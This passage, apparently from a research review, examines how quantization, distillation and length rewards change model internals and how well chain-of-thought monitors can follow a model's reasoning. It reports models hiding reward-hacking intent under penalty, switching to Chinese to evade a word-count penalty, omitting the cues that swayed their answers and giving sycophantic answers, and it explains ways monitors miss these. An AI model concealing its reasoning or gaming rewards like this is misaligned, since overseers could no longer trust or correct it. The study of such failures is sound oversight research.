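Quantization reduced classification accuracy only marginally, but its effect on explanations varied by model. DenseNet161 preserved its explanations far better at 4 bits than EfficientNet-B0 did at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the dense connections between DenseNet's layers make its features more stable, but they didn't test this. LIME alters images at random, so some of the drop for EfficientNet-B0 may be noise. With Grad-CAM, the other tool, that model's score fell less, to 0.670 at 8 bits and 0.593 at 4 bits.

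The new maps usually described the quantized models about as well as the old maps had described the originals. The researchers tested this by hiding the regions that each map marked as important and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell, then by revealing those regions first. Quantization had apparently changed which parts of an image some models relied on, but the tools could still find those parts when rerun. This looks more like tool mismatch than a loss of legibility. The danger would be in using an explanation of the original EfficientNet-B0 to justify the quantized version's decisions.

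Quantization-aware training may not remove this sensitivity. Rabbi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues that quantized image classifiers during training. EfficientNet-B0 was again highly sensitive, while another small classifier, SqueezeNet, was robust. Such heatmaps show which image regions a classifier relies on but not how it represents their contents, so we can't use them to determine whether the features of a language model trained at low precision would be harder to interpret.

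## Distillation: a small model that copies outputs but not necessarily mechanisms

Pruning and quantization alter the weights of a finished model, so a researcher can at least look for the original parts in the new version. Distillation instead trains a second, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The two may have different numbers of layers, and an overseer who has studied only the teacher can't assume that the student reaches its answers in the same way. Experiments so far show that students often work differently from their teachers, but seldom show that students are harder to understand.

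### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In its classic form, distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If a model's raw score for token i is fᵢ, its softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. For scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at T = 1, and 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 at T = 2. A higher temperature therefore shows the student more of the teacher's preferences among unlikely tokens. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities p to the student's probabilities q, averaged over the training text:

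L_KD = E[Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)]

The distillation loss is zero only when the teacher's and student's probabilities are identical, but it doesn't measure how either model computes them. Suppose the training text includes only rising sequences such as 3, 4, 5. A teacher that adds one to the last number and a student that adds one to the largest number so far would make the same predictions, and the loss would be zero. On 5, 4, 3, however, the teacher would predict 4 and the student 6. Because the two models use different methods, no refitted probe could find the teacher's rule in the student, as one could if the student's activations were only a rotation of the teacher's.

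### Learning from text the teacher wrote

To distill many reasoning models, developers instead have the teacher write out solutions, usually keep those with correct final answers, and train the student to predict that text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning, because proprietary models often don't reveal their probabilities and different model families split text into different tokens. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1.

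The two methods have related targets. If the teacher picks a token y at random according to p, the student's average loss on it is

E[−log q(y)] = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the second is the earlier divergence at T = 1. With unlimited samples, both methods would favor the same student. In practice, the student trains on only a few solutions to each question, and keeping only the correct ones changes the distribution.

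In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted it.

### Inside GPT-2 and its student

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) with its student DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters, 6 layers). The models' main task was to continue a number sequence scattered among other words. Each model's score was the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. This difference averaged 6.12 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. Even a difference of 3.75 makes the correct number about 40 times as likely as the last number given, so both models can do the task.

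To find the circuit behind this ability, they removed one attention head or MLP at a time, replacing its activations with averages from corrupted sequences. They kept every component whose removal reduced the lead by at least 20 percent. Removing everything outside the circuit reduced each model's lead by slightly less than 20 percent, while removing the circuit made the lead negative. They then used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to work out what the main components do. The table shows how much of its lead each model lost without a given head.

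| Role of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No such head |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the last token | 42% | 73% |
| Computes the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student had no counterpart to the first head, so an overseer who monitored repetition through that head could not do so in the student. It also lacked one of the teacher's MLPs, which pushed the teacher toward repeating the last number. Losing this fault is an improvement, but an overseer who had recorded it in the teacher would be guarding against a problem the student doesn't have.

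Two other teacher MLPs, which help compute the next number, apparently merged into a single MLP in the student. This MLP had a similarity of 0.63 to the first and 0.69 to the second. An overseer who switched it off to remove one of the teacher's two steps would probably remove both.

The student also relied more heavily on the heads it kept, so switching one off could do much more damage than tests on the teacher suggest. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the student started with a smaller lead. Removing the head that detects numbers reduced the lead by 2.0 logits in the teacher and 3.3 in the student, while removing the head that moves them reduced it by 2.5 and 2.7.

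Haskins and Adams found the same tendency in two other pairs: BERT with DistilBERT, and Llama 3.1 8B with Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter student. Removing a single component reduced the lead by an average of 3.1 percent in GPT-2 and 12.2 percent in DistilGPT2, 6.3 and 16.9 percent in the BERT pair, and 0.8 and 2.2 percent in the Llama pair. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher. Spreading the same total effect over half as many components would double the average, so size alone could explain much of the increase. Minitron's developers also pruned it before distilling it, so it is unclear which step was responsible for its results.

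One MLP in the BERT pair had very similar activations in the teacher and the student (0.93), but removing it reduced the teacher's lead by 77 percent and the student's by only 5 percent. Though a probe might transfer well between such components, an overseer would be wrong to conclude that they matter equally to the answer.

Haskins and Adams suggest that heavy reliance on a few components makes students less robust to unusual inputs. This is plausible, but they tested the effect of removing components, not the effect of unusual inputs.

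### What the alignment score can miss

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score. They first give each component c an influence I(c), which is the lead lost by removing it divided by the largest loss that any one component causes in that model. If removal improves the lead, the influence is 0. They then match each teacher component c to the student component c′ of the same type with the most similar activations. For heads, the similarity S is the cosine similarity of average activations, and for MLPs it compares the three main directions of activity. With n teacher components, the score is

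A = (1/n) Σ S(c, c′) × (1 − |I(c) − I(c′)|)

For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the sum.

On number sequences, the score was 0.978 for the Llama pair, 0.945 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.887 for the BERT pair. It was 0.765 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student. Adding noise to DistilGPT2's activations lowered its score to about 0.2, so the score responds to large differences.

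But a high score is only weak evidence that an analysis of the teacher applies to the student. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, and most have little influence on any one task. If four important components each differed from their matches by 0.5 in influence, the score would fall by at most 4 × 0.5 / 156, or about 0.013. Dividing by the largest loss also hides any general increase in how much the model relies on its components. When the sequences used number words instead of digits, DistilGPT2 preferred the wrong answer on average, but its score was 0.940.

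### Training the student to copy a circuit

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) added a loss term that rewards the student for copying parts of the teacher's mechanism. They point out that cosine similarity between different networks isn't inherently meaningful, because the networks' coordinates are arbitrary. The same problem affects the similarities in *Distilled Circuits*, where a low value could just mean that the student stores the same information in different directions.

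They instead use centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of inputs, they make a table for each head showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. They center the tables, and for a student table K and a teacher table L they compute

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) × tr(LL))

Rotating the activations doesn't change the tables, so it doesn't change CKA. A CKA of 1 means the two heads treat the same inputs as similar. The full loss is L_task + λΣ(1 − CKA), where L_task trains the student on the teacher's answers and the sum covers the paired heads.

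Wadhwa and colleagues pair the heads by removing each one and measuring accuracy. They say this matches heads by how much performance drops, but they subtract both results from the student's normal accuracy, so that baseline cancels out in the comparison. The method therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, and those heads could still have different functions.

The teacher was Llama 3 8B, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were tracking which object is in which box and inferring what a character in a story believes. Researchers had already studied circuits for both. This table gives the larger student's accuracy, first for the whole model and then with all attention heads outside the circuit disabled.

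| Training | Objects: whole model | Objects: circuit only | Beliefs: whole model | Beliefs: circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Answers plus CKA, matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Answers plus CKA, random pairs | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
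| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The second row may matter most for oversight. Ordinary distillation raised accuracy on objects by 6 points, but it raised the accuracy of the known circuit alone by only 1. Most of the improvement apparently depended on heads outside the circuit, which an overseer who knew only that circuit wouldn't examine.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the smaller student had adopted the teacher's method for tracking objects. Training on answers alone raised the average CKA of matched heads only from 0.37 to 0.41, while adding the CKA term raised it to 0.71. The larger increase was expected because training aimed for it, but two tests less tied to the training objective support it. In three key heads, attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.44 with answers alone and to 0.56 with the added term. The correlation between the causal importance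 of student heads and that of their teacher counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with the added term. So the student moved closer to the teacher's mechanism but did not fully reproduce it.

The method needs the teacher's weights, a circuit that researchers have already identified, and a student that can already do the task a little. It can't preserve mechanisms that nobody has found. Wadhwa and colleagues hope it will make students more interpretable, but they did not test whether people understood these students better.

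### New features in distilled reasoning models

Reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can examine the same student, at the same size, before and after distillation. They often use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary of features shared across several models and a separate decoder for each model. If d₀ and d₁ are a feature's decoder vectors before and after distillation, the ratio ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖) is about 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for a new one.

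*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) compared three R1-Distill models with the Qwen models DeepSeek built them from. Most features were shared, but some new ones responded to self-correction, often at the word "wait", or to checking a calculation. Removing features more specific to the distilled model made it less likely to write such words and had little effect on the original. Strengthening one feature made the model reason at great length about 5 − 1. These features are quite readable, but an overseer using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the original Qwen model could miss them because of the tool mismatch.

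*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of two Qwen models trained on the same data, some by imitating written solutions and others by reinforcement learning. Imitation quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed the models' features much less.

On-policy distillation seems to change the student's features least. Yu and colleagues distilled a student with 1.5 billion parameters from three different teachers and found no new features in it. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features, respectively, that were mainly their own, and the student acquired none of them. At least 98 percent of the student's frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20 percent, although about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed. One teacher hardly altered the student's predictions, so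 the lack of new features in that case is uninformative.

An SAE fitted to this student before distillation would probably still work afterward, but an alarm based on one of a teacher's own features would have no equivalent feature to monitor in the student.

The studies' results may differ partly because their crosscoders did. The other two studies used a common sparsity penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model, but Yu and colleagues avoided it. Yu and colleagues also found no new features after training a student on solutions its teacher had written, so imitation doesn't always add features.

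### What distillation does to written reasoning

Distilled models seem to depend heavily on their written reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked models for an answer before and after they reasoned. R1-Distill models changed their answer in 65 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, compared distilled models with their own teacher, the full R1. Reasoning raised accuracy on a mathematics test by about 10 points for three distilled models and about 5 for R1. In the same study, altering a distilled model's activations at key reasoning tokens could reverse its answer.

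This is encouraging for monitoring because the student evidently uses the text to reach its answer. But the text can still omit important influences on that answer. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues included a misleading hint, the reasoning of some distilled models led step by step to the suggested answer with no mention of the hint.

None of these experiments compares how often a teacher and its own student mention the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured this rate for 12 open reasoning models and found values from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, but it lists none of the models as distilled. So it remains an open question whether distilled reasoning is as faithful as the teacher's.

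There is better evidence that distillation can make reasoning less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. Training raised its accuracy from 74.7 to 84.1 percent, measured by combining 64 attempts at each question into one answer. But the share of reasoning steps that a judge model marked as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6 to 50.3 percent. The teacher's share was 17.3 percent. Two clinical experts checked 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found a smaller increase, of about 13 percentage points.

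Checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem, because the error rate in the reasoning rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even where both versions of the student answered correctly. About a quarter of the overall increase came from a few training solutions that the teacher wrote after seeing the answer. The effect was smaller in larger Qwen students, and a much weaker model, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after distillation. A doctor who reads the reasoning to check an answer would find it less reliable, but the error rate doesn't measure faithfulness, since a wrong step can still be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

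Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with on-policy distillation in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. They asked a small Qwen model questions about scientific papers, then edited each paper so that it supported a different answer. Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0 to 52.4 percent. But when the model had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept that answer after the edit 35.8 percent of the time, up from 20.1 percent before distillation. The share of its claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8 to 57.0 percent. An overseer who assumed that the model's answer came from the paper would therefore be wrong more often after distillation.

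Distillation doesn't have to cause this. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage contained the answer, the rate of unchanged answers fell to 14.8 percent and accuracy rose to 60.6 percent. Distillation can even make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a copy of the model receives extra information that encourages it to explain how it used or rejected a hint. The original model then trains on those explanations without the extra information.

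### Different from the teacher or harder to interpret?

A smaller student might be easier to analyze than its teacher. DistilGPT2's circuit for number sequences, for example, has far fewer components than GPT-2's. Haskins and Adams chose GPT-2 partly because extracting full circuits from larger models is difficult, and they did not attempt it for the Llama pair.

The student's head for computing the next number also looks more specialized than the teacher's. Haskins and Adams translated each head's output into tokens and looked at the top five. The correct next number was among them in 97 percent of cases for the student and 87 percent for the teacher. The last number given, a wrong answer, was among them in 4 percent of cases for the student and 59 percent for the teacher. The student also has fewer backup components, so removing one of its parts gives clearer evidence of what that part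 does.

Other students may be harder to interpret. DistilBERT's head for detecting numbers seemed to have a second function, and a small model might have to pack more features into each layer. The pairs in *Distilled Circuits* can't test whether such packing occurs, because each student's layers are as wide as its teacher's. Each student also differs from its teacher in both size and training. To isolate distillation's effect on interpretability, researchers would need to compare the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, using new SAEs for each.

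If a student works differently from its teacher but is no harder to interpret, an overseer can refit the teacher's interpretability tools and may not have to start from scratch. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple learned map between the activations of smaller and larger models from the same family. A probe from the smaller of two Pythia models reached similar accuracy on the larger one without retraining. SAEs transferred less well, but starting from a transferred SAE cut the computation needed to train a good new one by 30 to 50 percent. The paper did not present these models as teachers and students, and it moved tools from small models to large ones. An overseer who had studied only the teacher would need to move them from the large model to the small one.

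## Rewarding shorter written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one takes computation and adds to the wait. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't discourage this, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). Developers therefore reward brevity. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a training method from NVIDIA cut output length by more than 70 percent while exceeding the accuracy of all the earlier methods compared.

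Rewarding a model for shorter reasoning directly affects the text that overseers read, and the model may learn to leave out steps or influences they need to see. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that development choices could easily destroy this source of information.

A length reward puts pressure only on how much a model writes, whereas penalizing the content of its reasoning is known to be harmful. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models for reasoning openly about reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The models learned to hide their intent and kept hacking. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) place length rewards between that case and ordinary reinforcement learning,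 which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. They trained three models with three different length rewards. Afterward, the reasoning was usually a worse guide to the models' other answers, but a monitor could still detect most outside influences on an answer.

### Three ways to reward brevity

During training, ThinkPrune cuts off every response at L tokens. The reward is 1 if the truncated response gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

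L1 states a target length b in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let n be the length of the response. The reward is

r = C − α|b − n|

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A response loses reward for being too short as well as for being too long.

The group length penalty (GLP), which comes from the developers of the Kimi models, compares each response with others that the model wrote for the same problem. If n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, then

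λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

The reward is C + βλ for a correct answer and C + β × min(0, λ) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short.

Suppose a model writes two correct answers to one problem, using 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. With α = 0.0002, β = 1 and only these two answers in the group, the rewards are:

| Reward design | 1,000-token answer | 3,000-token answer |
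|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, budget of 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| ThinkPrune, budget of 2,000 | 1 | 0 |
| L1, target of 2,500 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| GLP | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Training makes the higher-scoring answers in a group more likely, so only differences in reward matter. With a 4,000-token budget, ThinkPrune gives the two answers the same reward, so it doesn't favor either. L1 favors the longer answer here because it is closer to the target length. GLP favors the shorter one, and would still do so if the answers were 100 and 300 tokens long. ThinkPrune therefore stops encouraging shorter answers once they all fit the budget, while GLP encourages them as long as correct answers differ in length.

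Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied these rewards to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using about 2,200 competition math problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Counting each target separately, there were five settings per model and 15 in all. Olmo3's output length varied little with the target. On a math test it wrote 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens on average, compared with 5,050 before training, so even its results for the 3,000-token target describe heavily shortened reasoning.

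### Predicting a model's other answers

Nobody can directly observe whether reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues test whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. They show a predictor, which is another language model, a question and the answer the first model gave. The predictor then guesses how the first model will answer a similar question. For example, the two questions may describe patients who differ only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The predictor guesses once without seeing the reasoning for the original question and once with it. If its accuracy is a_no without the reasoning and a_cot with it, then

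faithfulness = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For Qwen3-8B before length training, predictors were right 68.3 percent of the time without the reasoning and 77.8 percent with it. The reasoning therefore raised accuracy by 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, for a score of 30 percent.

Across seven sets of questions, mostly predictions about people such as patients or employees, faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows some of these results beside the average reasoning length and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test.

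| Model and training | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 1,595 | 89% | 29.8% |
| ThinkPrune | 588 | 86% | 29.6% |
| GLP | 382 | 87% | 33.1% |
| L1, target of 512 | 235 | 75% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 2,221 | 87% | 32.7% |
| ThinkPrune | 671 | 86% | 29.0% |
| GLP | 490 | 85% | 23.0% |
| L1, target of 512 | 399 | 79% | 24.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, original | 3,162 | 81% | 38.4% |
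| ThinkPrune | 1,763 | 80% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 590 | 77% | 29.7% |
| L1, target of 512 | 783 | 70% | 21.5% |

GLP on Qwen3-4B is the clearest case of a drop in faithfulness that developers wouldn't see in quality scores. It shortened the model's written reasoning on this test by 78 percent and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, while accuracy on a math test rose from 89 to 90 percent. Faithfulness fell by almost a third. But the same reward improved faithfulness in Qwen3-8B, so a developer can't predict the effect from the reward design alone.

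### Less consistent answers

A model's faithfulness score can fall even if its shorter reasoning is just as informative, because the score is limited by how consistently the model answers. If a model answers yes to a question 60 percent of the time and no the rest, even the best possible predictor will be right only 60 percent of the time. Suppose predictors reach 70 percent accuracy without the reasoning. If the model gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time, the highest possible score is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 67 percent. If consistency falls to 80 percent, the highest possible score halves to 33 percent.

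Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated these ceilings by asking each model every question ten times. In 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, lower ceilings explained more than half of the drop. Changes in faithfulness also correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Some of the correlation with consistency arises because consistency limits the faithfulness score by definition.

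For example, before L1 training, Olmo3 predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and answered no for 99 percent of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91 percent of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers matched glucose levels less reliably, and faithfulness fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. Consistency improved on other questions. When Qwen3-4B predicted whether bank customers would accept an offer, L1 raised consistency from 74.7 percent to about 84 percent and faithfulness by around 20 points.

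Inconsistency explains only part of the loss. For Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, lower ceilings accounted for only 24 and 28 percent of it, so the reasoning itself probably became less informative. The reasoning was also a poor guide when a changed detail altered the model's answer. In one example, Olmo3 considered a patient's low genetic risk, set it aside and settled on glucose, but it changed its answer for a patient with medium genetic risk. All three predictors guessed wrong after reading the reasoning but right without it. When the answer changed, the original models' reasoning lowered predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and length training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

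It is less certain how much of this comes from pressure on length. The researchers compared each trained model with its original version, not with a copy trained on the same problems without a length reward. More training on math could itself make a model less consistent on medical or banking questions. ThinkPrune, which puts no pressure on answers within the budget, caused no loss in two of the three models. That suggests the length pressure matters, but comparing against a copy trained without it would be a better test.

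The practical harm depends on what the overseer wants to learn. An auditor who reads a few explanations to find out which factors a model relies on will be misled if the model no longer reliably follows those explanations. This matters less for a monitor that checks whether one particular answer was improper, since it has less need to predict how the model would answer the next question.

### Detecting an outside influence

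For that second use, Lewis-Lim and colleagues add a cue to a question and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the cue changed the answer. Their measure, called g-mean², comes from Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It has to deal with the fact that a model may give the cued answer for its own reasons. Nobody can tell which individual answers the cue caused, but comparing answers with and without the cue gives a minimum share:

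R = [P(cued answer | cue) − P(cued answer | no cue)] / P(cued answer | cue)

A good monitor should flag at least this share of the cued answers, so its true positive rate is

TPR = min(1, P(flag | cue, cued answer) / R)

False alarms also count. Let TNR₀ be the share of responses the monitor leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and TNR₁ the share it leaves unflagged when there is a cue but the model gives a different answer. Then

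g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

For example, a model might give the cued answer 60 percent of the time with the cue and 20 percent without it. R is then (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.667. If the monitor flags half of the cued answers, its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75. If both true negative rates are 0.95, the score is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The researchers average the score over questions where the cue had a positive effect.

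One set of cues tested sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to please the user. The model gave advice on matters such as tax policy, given a profile, messages or browsing history that indicated the user's beliefs. No length-trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70 percent shorter. The shortest reasoning still tended to first summarize the user's profile and then relate the answer to the user's views.

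Medical cues were harder to detect. The researchers took 150 exam questions and added a sentence claiming that most colleagues or most doctors favored a particular wrong answer. For most length-trained models, the score fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 in all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B.

The reasoning failed to reveal the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor classified 40 percent as ignoring the cue, up from 6 percent before training. Adjusting the monitor cannot recover an influence that is missing from the text. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, for instance by writing that colleagues had correctly identified the answer. The share of such responses rose from 11 to 37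 percent. The scoring rules count a cue mentioned only as a final check as undetected, so some of this loss depends on how strict the monitor is. A monitor that flagged every mention would catch more of these cases but raise more false alarms.

These tests were also easier than real monitoring because the monitor's instructions stated the exact cue to look for, while an overseer often won't know what might have influenced an answer. The score doesn't measure how strongly the cue affects the model. GLP raised the effect on Olmo3 of the claim about most doctors from 25 to 39 percentage points, but a developer who checked only whether the influence was detectable would miss this increase.

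### Compression or a damaged model?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that how much training shortens the reasoning, relative to the original model, matters more than its absolute length. Across all settings, this relative shortening had a correlation of 0.68 with the loss. The absolute lengths don't support the simpler explanation for the medical results, that very short reasoning has no room to mention the cue. Olmo3 with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

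Other results in the study suggest that the way a developer shortens reasoning matters too. GLP and L1 with the 512-token target shortened Olmo3's reasoning by similar amounts (81 and 75 percent on general knowledge, 71 and 76 percent on math), but only that L1 setting caused a large drop in medical monitorability. It also reduced accuracy on the math test from 92 to 68 percent, while GLP reduced it only to 90. The two Qwen models lost 20 and 24 points of math accuracy with the same L1 target. The worst monitorability losses in the study therefore came with accuracy losses large enough that a developer would probably reject the models anyway.

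The shortening method also affects other safety properties. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested several ways of shortening reasoning in Qwen3-8B. L1 reduced the share of harmful requests handled safely from 68.8 percent to about 58 percent, but improved the model's accuracy across languages. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, lowered this safety score by only 3.5 points but hurt accuracy across languages. Telling the original model to be concise lowered the score by 5.8 points, so some loss can occur without changing the weights. These results give developers another reason to check more than accuracy, though the tests didn't measure monitorability.

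### Why studies disagree

Earlier findings are mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, found no consistent effect. Guan and colleagues linked longer reasoning to better monitoring. Differences in the penalty, the task and the measure could explain much of the variation in these results.

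The penalties differed in what they counted and when they applied. Kaufmann and colleagues penalized reasoning above a fixed length. Whether this removes useful reasoning depends on the limit. If a task needs 300 tokens of working and the limit is 100, a model can avoid the penalty only by leaving out steps or doing them without writing them down. If the limit is 1,000, dropping repetition is enough. MacDermott and colleagues penalized the number of words, and some of their models learned to carry out reward hacks while reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces would count very few. If that happened, a weak average effect might partly reflect models avoiding the penalty without shortening their reasoning much.

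The number of tokens needed for an honest explanation also varies by task. A model can admit in one sentence that it is following a user's preference. In the earlier example, where answers ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, leaving out a 20-token admission would raise the GLP reward by only 20 / 2,000, or 0.01. Explaining a difficult diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, so leaving that out could raise the reward much more. This fits the finding that sycophancy stayed visible in very short reasoning.

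The math problems that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used for training contained no cues, so even that small incentive was absent. Any loss of monitorability had to carry over from math to other tasks. A developer who applies a length reward to tasks where the model can cheat or flatter would directly reward it for leaving out the admission. The results on math-trained models may therefore understate the risk. They also don't cover long tasks in which a model uses tools and might pursue a hidden goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark of this kind, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough.

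The measured effect of a length penalty on faithfulness can reverse depending on how faithfulness is defined. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, planted hints such as a professor's opinion, searched the reasoning for words such as "professor" and found that a length penalty reduced faithfulness. Luc Feron and a co-author, in the undated post *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, examined the same models and broadly reproduced the decline with that method. They then asked a language model whether the reasoning used the hint to justify the answer. By this stricter standard, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased. A response that mentions the professor but says it will think independently counts as faithful only under the keyword search.

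Feron and a co-author found the same increase in faithfulness in two models they trained themselves, even when the strongest length penalty cut output to about 15 percent of its original length. Shorter responses were often more faithful to begin with, but favoring them explained only about 41 percent of the increase under that penalty. The researchers have no convincing explanation for the rest.

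The stricter definition doesn't fully explain why their result differs from the medical losses, because the monitor in the medical case also looked for meaningful influence, not just a mention. The training may matter more. Feron and the co-author penalized length only in correct answers and saw no loss of math accuracy in their checks. GLP treats correct answers similarly, and it also caused little loss of monitorability where accuracy held up. On current evidence, a penalty that leaves the model about as capable as before seems unlikely to hide simple cues.

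A test with planted hints can miss other changes, because a monitor might still notice the hint but not that the model skipped some of its work. In the same post, when a length-trained Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, its accuracy fell from 94 to 84 percent. In half of the wrong cases, it had skimmed paragraph by paragraph instead of checking each word, and this shortcut was visible in its reasoning. In a coding task, however, the most heavily compressed model often left out parts of the code it was supposed to copy unchanged, and a language model reading the reasoning could not detect the omissions.

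### What longer reasoning can restore

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A language model scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained everything needed to reach the output) and from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is √(coverage × legibility), so reasoning that scores 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility gets about 3.46.

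Their length penalty applied only when every sampled answer to a question was correct. It reduced the median reasoning length on difficult science questions from 681 to 230 tokens and the monitorability score from 3.794 to 3.480. On general questions, the score fell only from 3.958 to 3.872. Accuracy also fell, from 50.4 to 44.3 percent on the science questions and from 77.9 to 58.8 percent on competition math. The decline in monitorability is unsurprising, since the score measures completeness and every missing step lowers it. Reasoning that omits steps can still reveal that a user's opinion determined the answer, so this result is compatible with the robust detection of sycophancy.

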